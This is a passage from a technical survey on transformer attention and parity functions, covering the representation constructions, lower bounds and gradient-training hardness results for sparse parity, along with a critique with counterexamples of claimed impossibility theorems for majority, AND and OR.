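A head that attends equally to the $k$ relevant positions outputs $c/k$, where $c$ is now the number of ones among the relevant bits. This average determines the parity, which a feed-forward layer can compute with a zigzag function of $c/k$ that is high when $c$ is even and low when $c$ is odd.

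Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, the first version of their paper, use $k$ ReLU units for this. After multiplying the average by $k$, their layer computes

$$1+\sum_{j=1}^{k}(-1)^j(8j-4)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+0.5-j),$$

which should be +1 for even counts and −1 for odd counts. For $k=2$ the formula is correct at every count:

| $c$ | First unit: $-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.5)$ | Second unit: $12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1.5)$ | Output |
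|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −6 | 6 | 1 |

The formula continues to work for larger $k$, but it becomes sensitive to errors. Near the count $c$ its slope is $4c$ in size, so an error of $1/(4c)$ in the count is enough to bring the output to zero. At $c=10$ that is an error of 0.025. A gentler zigzag has the same values at whole numbers:

$$1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-2)+\cdots$$

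It also uses $k$ units, but its slope is always 2 or −2, so it tolerates any error below one half.

A feed-forward layer that receives only the average of $k$ bits needs at least $k-1$ ReLU units to compute their parity. With $m$ units, the output is a piecewise linear function of the average with at most $m+1$ pieces, and each piece crosses the threshold at most once. Parity changes $k$ times as the number of ones goes from 0 to $k$, so $m+1 \ge k$.

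Han and Ghoshdastidar's model has $k$ heads as well as $k$ units, but the extra heads only help to select the relevant positions. The position vectors lie on a circle in two dimensions, so each head's scores peak in one direction and it can pick out only one position. The average over all $k$ heads is then $c/k$. A single head can produce the same average if it has a separate score for every position. The circular arrangement also requires a very sharp softmax, because for $n=100$ the score of a neighbouring position is only 0.002 below the peak.

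Adding layers to the feed-forward network reduces the number of units much further. For $k=8$, replacing $c$ by $|c-4|$ keeps its parity and shrinks the range from 0–8 to 0–4. Replacing the result by its distance from 2 shrinks the range to 0–2. The distance of that value from 1 is 1 for even counts and 0 for odd counts. For example, a count of 7 becomes 3, then 1, then 0. Each step takes two ReLU units, because $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. For $k=1{,}024$, ten layers of two units replace a single layer of about a thousand units.

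Using one head and a wider feed-forward layer requires much less computation than adding heads, even with a single layer. For parity on 1,000 bits, 1,000 heads compute about a million attention weights. One head computes about a thousand, and the feed-forward layer adds a thousand units that each process a single number.

### What a layer of fixed size cannot do

The zigzag needs more units as the number of relevant bits grows. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at every input length $n$ if its number of heads, vector dimension and feed-forward width stay fixed, even if the token and position vectors change with $n$ in any way.

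Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings. For parity it is $n$, because every flip changes the answer. For majority, a flip changes the answer only when the number of ones is next to the halfway point. With $n=101$, the average sensitivity of majority is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

Each head's output is a ratio of linear expressions once the last bit is fixed, and the feed-forward layer and the output rule add only a fixed number of operations. The signs of a fixed list of polynomials of fixed degree therefore determine the answer, and flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes one of these signs. Daniel Kane proved that, on average over inputs, at most about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ possible bit flips change the sign of such a polynomial, up to a power of $\log n$. The same limit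 applies to the whole transformer, and it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. Majority has an average sensitivity on the order of $\sqrt n$ and one head can compute it, so the limit is nearly tight.

The zigzag does not contradict this theorem, because for parity on all $n$ bits its width is $n$ and the list of polynomials grows too. The theorem also does not rule out sparse parity with a fixed $k$, which has average sensitivity $k$ at every input length. One head with $k$ ReLU units can compute it for strings of any length.

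Hsu shows that, for readouts that are ratios of polynomials, the number of heads times the degree of the readout must be at least $n/4$. This is a factor of four below the exact count of $n$. One factor of two comes from reading the answer at the last input bit, which doubles the degree of each head's numerator and denominator in Hsu's model. The other comes from the readout, whose numerator and denominator can each contribute part of the required degree.

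For a linear readout, the theorem of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a stronger bound in Hsu's model. Fixing the last bit also fixes the query, and the heads must still compute the parity of the other $n-1$ bits, which requires at least $n-1$ heads. For $n=2$ this allows a single head, consistent with the one-head XOR example for this model.

Hsu extends the bound to ReLU networks by approximating them with ratios of polynomials. If the network has a fixed number of layers and the gap between its outputs for the two answers is not extremely small, then the number of heads times the width raised to the power of the depth must grow almost in proportion to $n$. One head with a single layer of $n$ units matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so the zigzag is close to the narrowest single-layer network that works with one head. With two layers, the bound requires a width of only about $\sqrt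 n$.

### A second attention layer removes the growth

A fixed-size transformer with two attention layers can compute parity at every input length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, gave the first explicit construction, with two heads per layer and nine-dimensional vectors. They adapted a feed-forward network for parity that David Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986, which has one unit for each possible count and so grows with the input length $n$. Chiang and Cholak instead compare the count with one possible value at each input position, so longer inputs add comparisons without making the transformer larger.

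An extra token at position 0 serves as the query token. In the first layer, a head with equal weights gives every position the average number of ones. Each position also has its own number, scaled by the input length, in its position vector. The feed-forward layer at position $i$ then computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c-i-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(c-i+1),$$

again scaled by the input length. The expression equals 1 when $i=c$ and 0 at every other position, so it places a marker at the position whose number equals the count. In the string 10110, which has three ones, the marker is at position 3.

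The second layer only has to determine whether the marker is at an odd or an even position. One of its heads gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive for an odd count and negative for an even one. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it answered correctly on all the strings they tested, with lengths up to 1,000.

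However, the margin shrinks quickly as the input gets longer. For 99 bits and the extra token, with the constant in the second layer's scores set to 1, the final score is only about 0.00015 away from zero, so the output probability for an odd count is about 0.50004. Layer normalisation without its usual stabilising constant restores confidence at all lengths.

The construction also needs the input length in its position vectors, which is a problem for language models that process text from left to right. Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe later constructions that avoid this, including one with three layers and their own with four. Their four-layer construction uses ordinary softmax attention, no layer normalisation, and position vectors that do not depend on the input length. It also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones. Chiang and Cholak's construction and the theorem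 on one-layer transformers together show that two is the smallest number of attention layers with which a fixed-size transformer can compute parity at every length.

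## Why gradient training struggles with parity

One head with a feed-forward layer can represent the parity of any $k$ hidden bits, but gradient training rarely finds the right weights once $k$ is more than a few. Each training step uses a gradient averaged over examples, and for parity on uniform random bits, that average depends only very weakly on which bits are relevant.

### The gradient of one head

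Take a head whose scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ depend only on position, with the query token masked out and all bits and labels coded as ±1. Its output is $z=\sum_j a_jx_j$. A linear readout predicts $vz+c$, and the loss is $L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[(y-vz-c)^2]$. Raising the score of position $i$ increases that position's weight at the expense of the others, and the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_i}=a_i(x_i-z).$$

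The same derivative appears in the proofs of *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. By the chain rule, gradient descent moves $s_i$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=v\,a_i\,\mathbb E\big[(y-vz-c)(x_i-z)\big].$$

Suppose training starts from uniform attention, so that every $a_i$ is $1/n$. For independent fair bits, $x_i$ and $z$ both average zero, which removes the term with $c$. The averages of $zx_i$ and $z^2$ are both $1/n$, so the term with $vz$ cancels too. This leaves

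$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\frac{v}{n}\,(\rho_i-\bar\rho),\qquad \rho_i=\mathbb E[y\,x_i],$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the mean of $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n$. The push on a position is therefore proportional to its single-bit correlation minus the average over all positions. For majority on 3 of 100 bits, $\rho_i$ is 0.5 on the support and 0 elsewhere, so $\bar\rho=0.015$. The three relevant scores rise at a rate of $0.00485v$ and the other 97 fall at a rate of $0.00015v$.

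These directions are right only if $v$ is positive. Gradient descent moves $v$ in proportion to $\bar\rho-v/n$, so if the correlations are positive, a negative $v$ eventually becomes positive. Until then, the head shifts attention away from the relevant bits.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) gives a related result for a model with trained token vectors. The first gradient step moves each token's vector along the output direction by an amount proportional to the token's average signed frequency, which measures how strongly the token's presence is associated with the label.

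### Single-bit correlations

For majority, AND and OR, changing a relevant bit from −1 to +1 can only move the answer towards 1. The correlation then equals the probability that the bit decides the answer. In a majority of $k$ bits, this happens when the other $k-1$ bits are tied. It happens in AND when the other bits are all +1, and in OR when they are all −1.

Flipping a relevant bit $x_i$ always flips the parity $y$, but the direction of the change depends on the other relevant bits. The product $y\,x_i$ is the parity of those other $k-1$ bits, which averages to zero whenever $k\ge2$.

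| Function | Correlation on the support | $k=3$ | $k=51$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (odd $k$) | $\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}\big/2^{k-1}$ | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| AND and OR | $1/2^{k-1}$ | 0.25 | $9\times10^{-16}$ |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $N$ examples, the measured correlation of an irrelevant bit typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. For majority on 51 bits, the correlation of each relevant bit is eleven times this, so it stands out. For parity, the measured correlations of relevant and irrelevant bits alike differ from zero only because of sampling noise.

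With a linear readout, further training doesn't help. For any attention weights that depend only on position, the exact average loss for parity is

$$L=\tfrac12\Big(1+c^2+v^2\sum_j a_j^2\Big).$$

The support does not appear in this formula, so gradient descent on the exact average follows the same path whichever bits are relevant. It shrinks $v$ and $c$ towards zero, until the model predicts 0 for every string. If the scores also depend on the bits, the output contains small products of bits and the gradient does depend on the support, but for fixed $k$ this dependence is only on the order of $1/n^k$. No such head can represent parity in any case.

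### The Fourier gap

A feed-forward layer replaces the linear prediction with $\varphi(z)$ for some nonlinear function $\varphi$. Starting again from uniform attention, the part of the push on $s_i$ that involves the label is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\big[y\,\varphi'(z)\,(x_i-z)\big].$$

By symmetry, the remaining part and the term with $-z$ are the same for every position. Relevant and irrelevant positions therefore differ only in the average of $y\,x_i\,\varphi'(z)$. The product $y\,x_i$ is the parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits if position $i$ is relevant, and a parity of $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant.

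A Fourier coefficient of a function is the average of the function times a parity, and its order is the number of bits in that parity. The relevant scores separate from the rest at a rate of $1/n$ times the difference between the order $k-1$ and order $k+1$ coefficients of $\varphi'(z)$.

For XOR, a quadratic layer $\varphi(z)=qz^2$ is enough to give a training signal. Its derivative $2qz$ has order-1 coefficients of $2q/n$ and no order-3 coefficients, so the two relevant scores gain on the others at a rate of $2q/n^2$. If $q$ is negative, training moves attention away from the relevant pair. For parity on four bits, the quadratic layer gives no signal, because its derivative has no coefficient of order 3 or 5. A polynomial $\varphi$ needs degree at least $k$ to give a signal for parity on $k$ bits.

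In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) turned this difference between coefficients into a general condition. A function has a Fourier gap of $\gamma$ at the support if every coefficient on $k-1$ of the relevant bits is at least $\gamma$ larger in absolute value than every coefficient on the $k$ relevant bits plus one other. One can then identify the support from a sufficiently accurate gradient.

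Barak and colleagues' main example is a single ReLU neuron with all input weights equal to 1. Its derivative is 1 when the sum of the bits is positive and 0 otherwise, which is majority on all $n$ bits up to a shift and a factor of two. A head with uniform attention followed by one ReLU unit with its bend at zero has the same derivative. They use the closed form of majority's Fourier coefficients to prove a gap of at least $0.03\,(n-1)^{-(k-1)/2}$ for even $k$. The table gives the values for $n=101$.

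| $k$ | Coefficient size for relevant bits (order $k-1$) | Coefficient size for irrelevant bits (order $k+1$) | $1/\text{gap}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.00080 | about 160 |
| 4 | 0.00080 | 0.000025 | about 1.6 million |
| 6 | 0.000025 | 0.0000013 | about 1.8 billion |

The last column shows roughly how many examples must be averaged to reveal the gap. The relevant bits have a coefficient at least 19 times larger in every row, so the signal is clear in an exact gradient. In an estimated gradient, sampling noise hides it unless the batch is very large.

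Majority gives no gap for odd $k$. Flipping all $n$ bits reverses the majority, so all its even-order coefficients are zero, and the two relevant orders, $k-1$ and $k+1$, are both even when $k$ is odd. Moving the bend of the ReLU away from zero generally restores a signal.

Barak and colleagues use the gap to prove that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer learns sparse parity for even $k$. The network's width depends on $k$ but not on $n$, its initial weights are random signs, and each batch holds on the order of $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, the relevant positions already stand out after the first step. They also trained networks with much smaller batches and other initial weights, which the theorem does not cover. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on their account, in which gradient descent gradually amplifies the relevant bits during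 a long plateau in measured performance.

### The statistical query bound

Small coefficients also occur beyond majority, and statistical query bounds cover every function that a learner might average. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998, the learner submits a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance $\tau$.

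Different parities are uncorrelated on uniform bits. As a result, the squares of a function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most its own mean square, which here is at most 1. A query can therefore have a correlation larger than $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. For every other support, the reply may be the one that would fit coin-flip labels. Each query thus rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidate supports, and a learner that makes $T$ queries needs

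$$\frac{T}{\tau^2}\ \gtrsim\ \binom nk,$$

which is on the order of $n^k$ for fixed $k$.

With 30 bits there are 4,060 possible supports of size 3 and 155,117,520 of size 15. At a tolerance of 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 of them, so a learner needs at least about 40 queries for $k=3$ and 1.5 million for $k=15$. Each individual label carries up to one bit of information, so in principle about 12 well-chosen examples could identify the support for $k=3$ and about 27 for $k=15$. The learner needs more queries than this because each query gives it only an average over examples.

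In gradient descent, each entry of an averaged gradient acts as one query. Averaging over $B$ examples gives each query a tolerance of about $1/\sqrt B$. The bound suggests that the product of the numbers of parameters, steps and examples per step must be roughly $n^k$ or more. A bigger network or batch reduces the number of steps needed but not the total work.

How hard this is depends on whether $k$ stays fixed as the input grows:

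| Input length $n$ | Supports with $k=3$ | Supports with $k=n/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,060 | 155,117,520 |
| 60 | 34,220 | $1.2\times10^{17}$ |
| 100 | 161,700 | $1.0\times10^{29}$ |

For fixed $k$, the number of supports grows polynomially with the input length $n$. Doubling a long input multiplies the number of supports by about 8 for $k=3$ and by about 1,000 for $k=10$. When $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the number grows exponentially.

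For fixed $k$, gradient training can come close to the bound. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, train a feed-forward network with updates that use only the signs of the gradient entries and ignore very small ones. They prove that about $n^{k-1}$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Each example supplies $n$ numbers per neuron, so the total is about $n^k$ queries, times a factor that depends on $k$.

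Training fails at modest input lengths when the support is a large random subset of the bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose the support at random from all subsets, so it contained half the bits on average. They trained a feed-forward network with $10n$ ReLU units, more than enough to represent any of these parities. At about 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance throughout training.

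Their explanation is based on how much the gradient varies from one support to another. With squared loss, the gradient of a model $f$ is the average of $f\,\nabla f-y\,\nabla f$, and only the second term depends on the label. The average of $y\,\nabla f$ consists of the correlations between the target parity and the entries of $\nabla f$. Summed over all parities, the squares of these correlations are at most $G^2$, the mean squared size of $\nabla f$. If the support is equally likely to be any of $|P|$ candidates, the variance of the gradient across supports is at most $G^2/|P|$. For $n=30$ and $k=15$, the standard deviation is at most about $0.00008\,G$.

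### Kim and Suzuki's theorem for finite samples

The variance bound applies to the exact average over all strings, but real training uses $N$ examples. On a finite sample, the correlation between two different parities is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ instead of exactly zero, so the gradient can vary more from one support to another. Kim and Suzuki extend the impossibility result to training on finite samples.

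The analysis assumes independent fair bits, noiseless labels and a support drawn uniformly from all subsets of size $k$, where $k$ is proportional to $n$. The model can be any differentiable function with a bounded gradient, as long as it processes each example separately. The training algorithm minimises the squared error on the $N$ examples using only an oracle that returns the gradient of this loss with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

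If $N$ grows exponentially with $n$, there is an oracle with exponentially small error that prevents learning from polynomially many queries. With this oracle, any algorithm that makes polynomially many queries has a squared error on new strings, averaged over supports, of at least 1 minus an exponentially small amount. Always answering 0 gives a squared error of exactly 1, so the algorithm learns almost nothing.

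For polynomially many examples the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the model's gradient is at most of order $n^{\nu_1}$, the oracle's error is of order $n^{-\nu_2}$ and the algorithm makes at most on the order of $n^{\nu_3}$ queries. Its error is then at least $1-O(n^{-\nu_4})$, provided that $N$ is at least of order

$$n^{\,4\nu_1+4\nu_2+2\nu_3+2\nu_4+1}.$$

The proof starts by showing that, with high probability, every pair of different parities has a correlation of at most $\sqrt{4n/N}$ on the sample. This limits how strongly $\nabla f$ can correlate with many parities at once. The variance of the gradient across supports is then at most

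$$2\max\!\Big(\frac1{|P|},\sqrt{\frac{4n}{N}}\Big)\,G_{\max}^2,$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest size of $\nabla f$ on any input.

At any given weights, the gradient for nearly every support is therefore close to the average gradient over all supports. Kim and Suzuki's oracle returns this average if the true gradient is within $\varepsilon$ of it, and returns the true gradient otherwise. For most supports, the algorithm receives the average at every step, which contains no information about the support. It therefore produces the same model for all of these supports, and a single model cannot fit them all.

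The impossibility result requires more examples when the oracle is more precise, because a small sample contains accidental correlations that differ between supports. With more examples, these correlations shrink and the gradients for different supports become harder to tell apart. More data therefore strengthens the result, but this does not mean a practical learner does better with less data.

The polynomial version is far from the scale of real experiments. For gradients of order $\sqrt n$ and the oracle precision in their comparison, Kim and Suzuki need slightly more than $n^{11}$ examples. Their own experiments use $n = 64$, for which $n^{11}$ is about $7\times10^{19}$, but only 100,000 training examples. With 100,000 examples and 350 steps, the proof's final inequality gives a nontrivial bound only if the oracle's error exceeds about $8\,G_{\max}$, which is larger than the gradient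 itself. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with $n$, but it does not predict the results of those training runs.

### What the impossibility results leave open

The oracle is a worst case because its error always removes exactly the part of the gradient that depends on the support, whereas the sampling error in ordinary training varies from step to step and can average out. Kim and Suzuki note that an earlier theorem by Wies and colleagues, stated for any sufficiently imprecise gradient, holds only for certain adversarial errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that turning any oracle result into a bound for a concrete training algorithm requires a proof that imprecise averages can reproduce the algorithm's behaviour.

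Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal link between statistical queries and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) "tenuous" and instead prove lower bounds for unmodified SGD by analyzing its sampling noise. When this noise is much larger than the useful gradient, the weights move almost like a random walk, and a random direction in $n$ dimensions barely overlaps with the few relevant ones. They show that two-layer networks trained with SGD cannot learn certain periodic functions, which are continuous relatives of parity, in polynomially many steps.

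Statistical query bounds also concern the worst support among many, so they do not cover a single known target such as the parity of all $n$ bits. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove a bound for any fixed support. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian initial weights and Gaussian noise in every update. Training such a network on the exact average loss makes no meaningful progress unless the number of steps, or another parameter such as the width, is exponential in $k$.

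The reason is again the size of the Fourier coefficients. For a neuron with equal weights on 101 bits, the coefficient of order 101 is about 0.04. For Gaussian weights, the bound by Shoshani and Shamir puts its typical size below 0.00001. This is consistent with the finding by Abbe and colleagues that networks can learn the parity of all bits from random-sign initial weights but not from Gaussian ones. The theorem has large constants, however, so for a network with 100 units, 2,000 input bits, 1,000 steps and noise of unit variance, it applies only when $k$ is at least about 1,500.

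None of these results is specific to attention. Kim and Suzuki's proof uses only the size of the model's gradient, so the same bound holds for a single head, a deep transformer and a feed-forward network, and it cannot show that attention learns parity less well than other architectures. The bound applies only to training on final answers. Kim and Suzuki use it as a baseline for training with intermediate targets, which succeeds with equally imprecise gradients.

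Nor is noiseless parity a hard problem for every algorithm, since Gaussian elimination can solve for the support. In this example with four bits, $p_i$ is 1 if position $i$ is in the support and 0 otherwise, and the equations are modulo 2:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | $p_1=1$ |
| 1100 | 1 | $p_1+p_2=1$ |
| 0110 | 1 | $p_2+p_3=1$ |
| 0011 | 1 | $p_3+p_4=1$ |

Substituting from the top gives $p_2=0$, $p_3=1$ and $p_4=0$, so the support is positions 1 and 3. Elimination takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or about a million for $n=100$, even when $k=50$ and there are $10^{29}$ possible supports. Elimination works because it combines examples with one another, whereas an averaged gradient adds up contributions computed from each example separately.

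Elimination breaks down when some labels are wrong, because adding equations together also adds their errors. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a sum of 50 equations is correct about 68 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, it is correct barely more than half the time. Researchers believe that learning sparse parity from noisy labels requires about $n^{ck}$ steps for some constant $c$, whatever the algorithm.

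Gradient training can carry out Gaussian elimination if the network is designed for it. Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that the gradients on individual examples can reveal the support even though their average does not. They constructed an artificial network on which stochastic gradient descent learns parity in polynomial time. The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity therefore holds only under conditions on the network, the initial weights or the precision of the gradient.

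The difficulty also depends on the examples being independent. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) studies data in which each string differs from the previous one in at most one bit. A parity's label changes exactly when a relevant bit flips, so comparing neighbouring examples reveals which bits are relevant. If each step flips a randomly chosen bit with probability one half, it takes about 370 steps on average for all three relevant bits among 100 to flip at least once.

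Cornacchia and colleagues prove that gradient training of a feed-forward network can exploit this if the loss compares changes in the prediction with changes in the label. For fixed $k$, the number of examples needed grows almost linearly with $n$, compared with about $n^{k-1}$ in Kou and colleagues' result for independent examples. However, Cornacchia and colleagues also prove that noisy gradient descent with large batches and a standard loss on individual examples gains no comparable advantage from the same data.

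## Claims that gradient training cannot learn majority, AND or OR

Two theoretical papers from spring 2025 extend the impossibility results for parity to functions that a single head can represent. One covers majority, and the other, by Hu and colleagues, covers AND and OR. Both assume uniform random bits and a hidden support whose size $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$. The majority theorem is false. The AND and OR result is correct after a small repair, but it holds for any training method, because the labels carry almost no information about the support.

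### The majority theorem and three counterexamples

The majority theorem, published in April 2025, adapts the finite-sample parity result in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. Both results cover any differentiable model with polynomially bounded gradients. The bits and labels are ±1, the support is random, and the algorithm accesses the $N$ examples only through an approximate gradient oracle.

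The conclusion is also the same as for parity. If $N$ is at least a certain power of $n$, some oracle keeps the squared error on new strings above $1-O(n^{-c})$ after polynomially many queries, and with exponentially many examples the error stays exponentially close to 1. The paper's abstract describes the error as growing exponentially with the input length, but an error of 1 is just the error of a model that always answers 0.

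This conflicts with the perceptron's mistake bound of $nk$, which is 5,100 for majority on 51 of 100 bits. But the perceptron updates on individual examples, so a fair test needs a differentiable model and averaged gradients. A linear model $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j$ meets all the theorem's conditions, since its gradient always has norm $\sqrt n$.

A linear model beats the theorem's bound even without training data. Suppose all $n$ weights equal $a$. For odd $k$, each relevant bit has correlation $\rho\approx\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$ with the label, so the squared error is

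$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(y-a\textstyle\sum_jx_j\big)^2\Big]=1-2ak\rho+a^2n.$$

The best choice is $a=k\rho/n$, which gives an error of $1-(k\rho)^2/n$, or about $1-\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac kn$. For $n=100$ and $k=51$ the error is 0.67, whichever 51 positions form the support. The majority of the hidden bits tends to agree with the majority of the whole string, so a guess based on all the bits has a lower error than guessing 0. This algorithm ignores the oracle's replies, so it has the same error with any oracle.

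One gradient step then finds the support. If all weights start at zero, an exact gradient step with learning rate 1 sets each weight $w_j$ to its single-bit correlation, which is $\rho$ on the support and 0 elsewhere. For $n=100$ and $k=51$, the weights on the support are 0.112.

The sign of the model's output now equals the majority on every string. The squared error is $1-k\rho^2=0.36$, the lowest any linear model can reach, and it tends to $1-2/\pi\approx0.363$ as $k$ grows. The error isn't zero because a linear output grows with the size of the majority while the label is always ±1.

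Using estimated gradients instead of exact ones changes the result little. Sampling noise from $N$ examples adds about $n/N$ to the squared error, and an oracle error of $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon^2$. With 10,000 examples, the squared error is about 0.37 and the model gets the sign right on about 97 per cent of new strings. For this model the theorem requires more than $n^3$ examples, which is more than a million at $n=100$. That many examples would reduce the sampling term to less than 0.0001.

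A single attention head can also learn majority in one step. Suppose the scores depend only on position and start equal, the query token is masked out, and the prediction is the head's output ($v=1$, $c=0$). The step then raises the relevant scores above the others by $\rho/n$ per unit of learning rate. With $n=100$, $k=51$ and a learning rate of 3,500, one gradient step on the exact average loss creates a gap of 3.93. Because this exceeds $\ln 49\approx3.89$, the 49 irrelevant bits together cannot outweigh a majority of one among the relevant bits, and the sign of the head's output is correct on all $2^{100}$ strings. Refitting $v$ lowers the squared error to 0.36. The learning rate is unusually large, but the theorem limits only the number of queries.

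The successful training runs in *What transformers learn when they solve majority* don't test whether training can find a hidden support, because the majority in that task is taken over the whole string.

### Where the majority proof goes wrong

The proof follows the parity proof step by step, but several of the steps depend on properties that only parity has.

| Property used in the proof | Parity | Majority |
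|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the labels of two different supports | 0 | about 1/3 for typical supports when $k=n/2$ |
| Share of supports that give the answer 1 on a typical string | exponentially close to 1/2 | often far from 1/2 |
| Labels of a support and its complement | differ by a factor equal to the product of all bits | no such relation |

Kim and Suzuki start from a variance bound that requires any two candidate targets to be uncorrelated. The majority proof assumes that majority targets are also uncorrelated, and treats the product of two majority labels as a fair coin flip.

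Majorities over different supports can be correlated, even when the supports are small. For example, the majority of positions 1, 2 and 3 and the majority of positions 1, 2 and 4 agree on three quarters of all strings, which is a correlation of 1/2. If the first two bits agree, the two majorities are equal. If the first two bits differ, the majorities equal the third and fourth bits respectively, which agree half the time.

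As a result, the proof's bound on the variation in the gradient fails. For the linear model with $n=100$ and $k=51$, the variance across supports is $k\rho^2(1-k/n)=0.315$, but with $10^{10}$ examples the proof bounds it by 0.02. More examples lower the bound towards zero but don't change the true variance, because sampling doesn't cause the differences between supports.

The proof also depends on a counting lemma, which states that if each bit value occurs at least $k/2$ times in a string, the share of supports with answer 1 is exponentially close to one half. A string of length $n=4r$ in which $r$ bits are −1 satisfies this condition when $k=2r$. No support can contain more than $r=k/2$ of the −1s, and the lemma counts a tie as a 1, so every support gives the answer 1, and the share is 1 for every $r$ rather than close to one half. For $r=1$, the string −1, +1, +1, +1 has six supports of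 size two, and none of them contains more than one −1.

The lemma also fails for typical strings, so excluding such unbalanced strings, which are rare when $n$ is large, doesn't repair the proof. For example, with $n=100$, $k=51$ and a string with 55 bits equal to +1 and 45 equal to −1, a random support has a majority of +1s about 85 per cent of the time. More than a third of all random strings are at least this unbalanced. The imbalance of a typical string and the spread of the sum over a random support both grow like $\sqrt n$, so the share of supports with a majority of +1s doesn't approach one half as $n$ grows.

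The appendix justifies the lemma by treating its error as a binomial tail, the probability that a count lands far from its mean. But for $n=100$, $k=50$ and a string with 50 bits equal to −1, the count's mean and the threshold $k/2$ are both 25, so the relevant probability is not a tail.

Another step replaces the support with its complement, using the identity that the label on one equals the label on the other times the product of all $n$ bits. Kim and Suzuki use this identity correctly for parity, but it fails for majority. For example, if six bits with a single −1 are split into two halves of three, both halves have a majority of +1s, but the product of all six bits is −1.

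Repairing these steps would not make the theorem true, because the linear models contradict its conclusion as well as its proof. Hu and colleagues nevertheless accepted the majority theorem a month later. They suggest that the method suits parity and majority because both functions output 0 and 1 equally often on random strings. But the proof also needs each typical string to split the possible supports evenly, which is a stronger condition.

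### AND and OR have almost constant labels

Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that AND and OR are "unsolvable with a single-head softmax-attention mechanism alone" when $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$. They mean that one head cannot learn these functions, since they agree that it can represent both. The learning task is to identify the support from $N$ uniform random strings and their labels.

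In this setting, only finding the support is difficult. Predicting the label is trivial, because always answering 0 for AND or 1 for OR is almost never wrong. For $k=50$, the error rate is about one in $10^{15}$.

The theorem describes the support by a list of $n$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_n$, where $v_j$ is 1 if position $j$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. The algorithm returns estimates $f_1,\dots,f_n$. As printed, the theorem gives

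$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_j|v_j-f_j|\Big]\ \ge\ \min\Big(\frac kn,\,1-\frac kn\Big)-e^{-\Theta(n)}.$$

The left side is the smallest error at any position. An algorithm that always returns zeros has no error at irrelevant positions, so the left side is 0 whenever $k<n$. For $k=n/2$ the right side is close to 1/2, so the printed inequality is false.

The proof in the appendix establishes a different statement, in which the position is fixed before the average is taken:

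$$\mathbb E\,|v_j-f_j|\ \ge\ \min\Big(\frac kn,\,1-\frac kn\Big)-e^{-\Theta(n)}\qquad\text{for every position } j.$$

With $k=n/2$, the average error at every position is at least about 1/2, which is what an algorithm gets by always guessing 1/2. This statement is correct and is a meaningful claim about how hard it is to find the support.

The argument has three steps:

1. With high probability, all $N$ labels are 0, because a label of 1 is so rare.
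2. A string labelled 0 rules out only the supports that lie entirely within its ones. Hu and colleagues show that no string in the sample is likely to have more than $15n/16$ ones, so all the strings together rule out only a tiny share of the supports.
3. Nearly every support is therefore consistent with the same data. The algorithm must return the same estimates for all of these supports, and no single list of numbers fits them all.

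The proof covers up to about $(16/15)^{k/2}$ examples, which is about ten million for $n=1{,}000$ and $k=500$ but five for $n=100$ and $k=50$. A more direct count gives a much stronger result. A random string has ones at every position in a given support with probability $2^{-k}$, so $N$ strings labelled 0 rule out on average at most a fraction $N/2^k$ of the supports. For $k=50$, a million examples rule out on average less than one support in a billion.

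Neither version of the argument involves gradients, attention or limits on computing time. The proof would apply equally to a program that checked every possible support against the data. Hu and colleagues describe the task without extra training signals as computationally intractable but "statistically learnable with sufficient data". Their proof establishes neither claim, because it covers only datasets too small for any method.

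Hu and colleagues had posted no revised version of the paper by January 2026.

### When the labels do reveal the support

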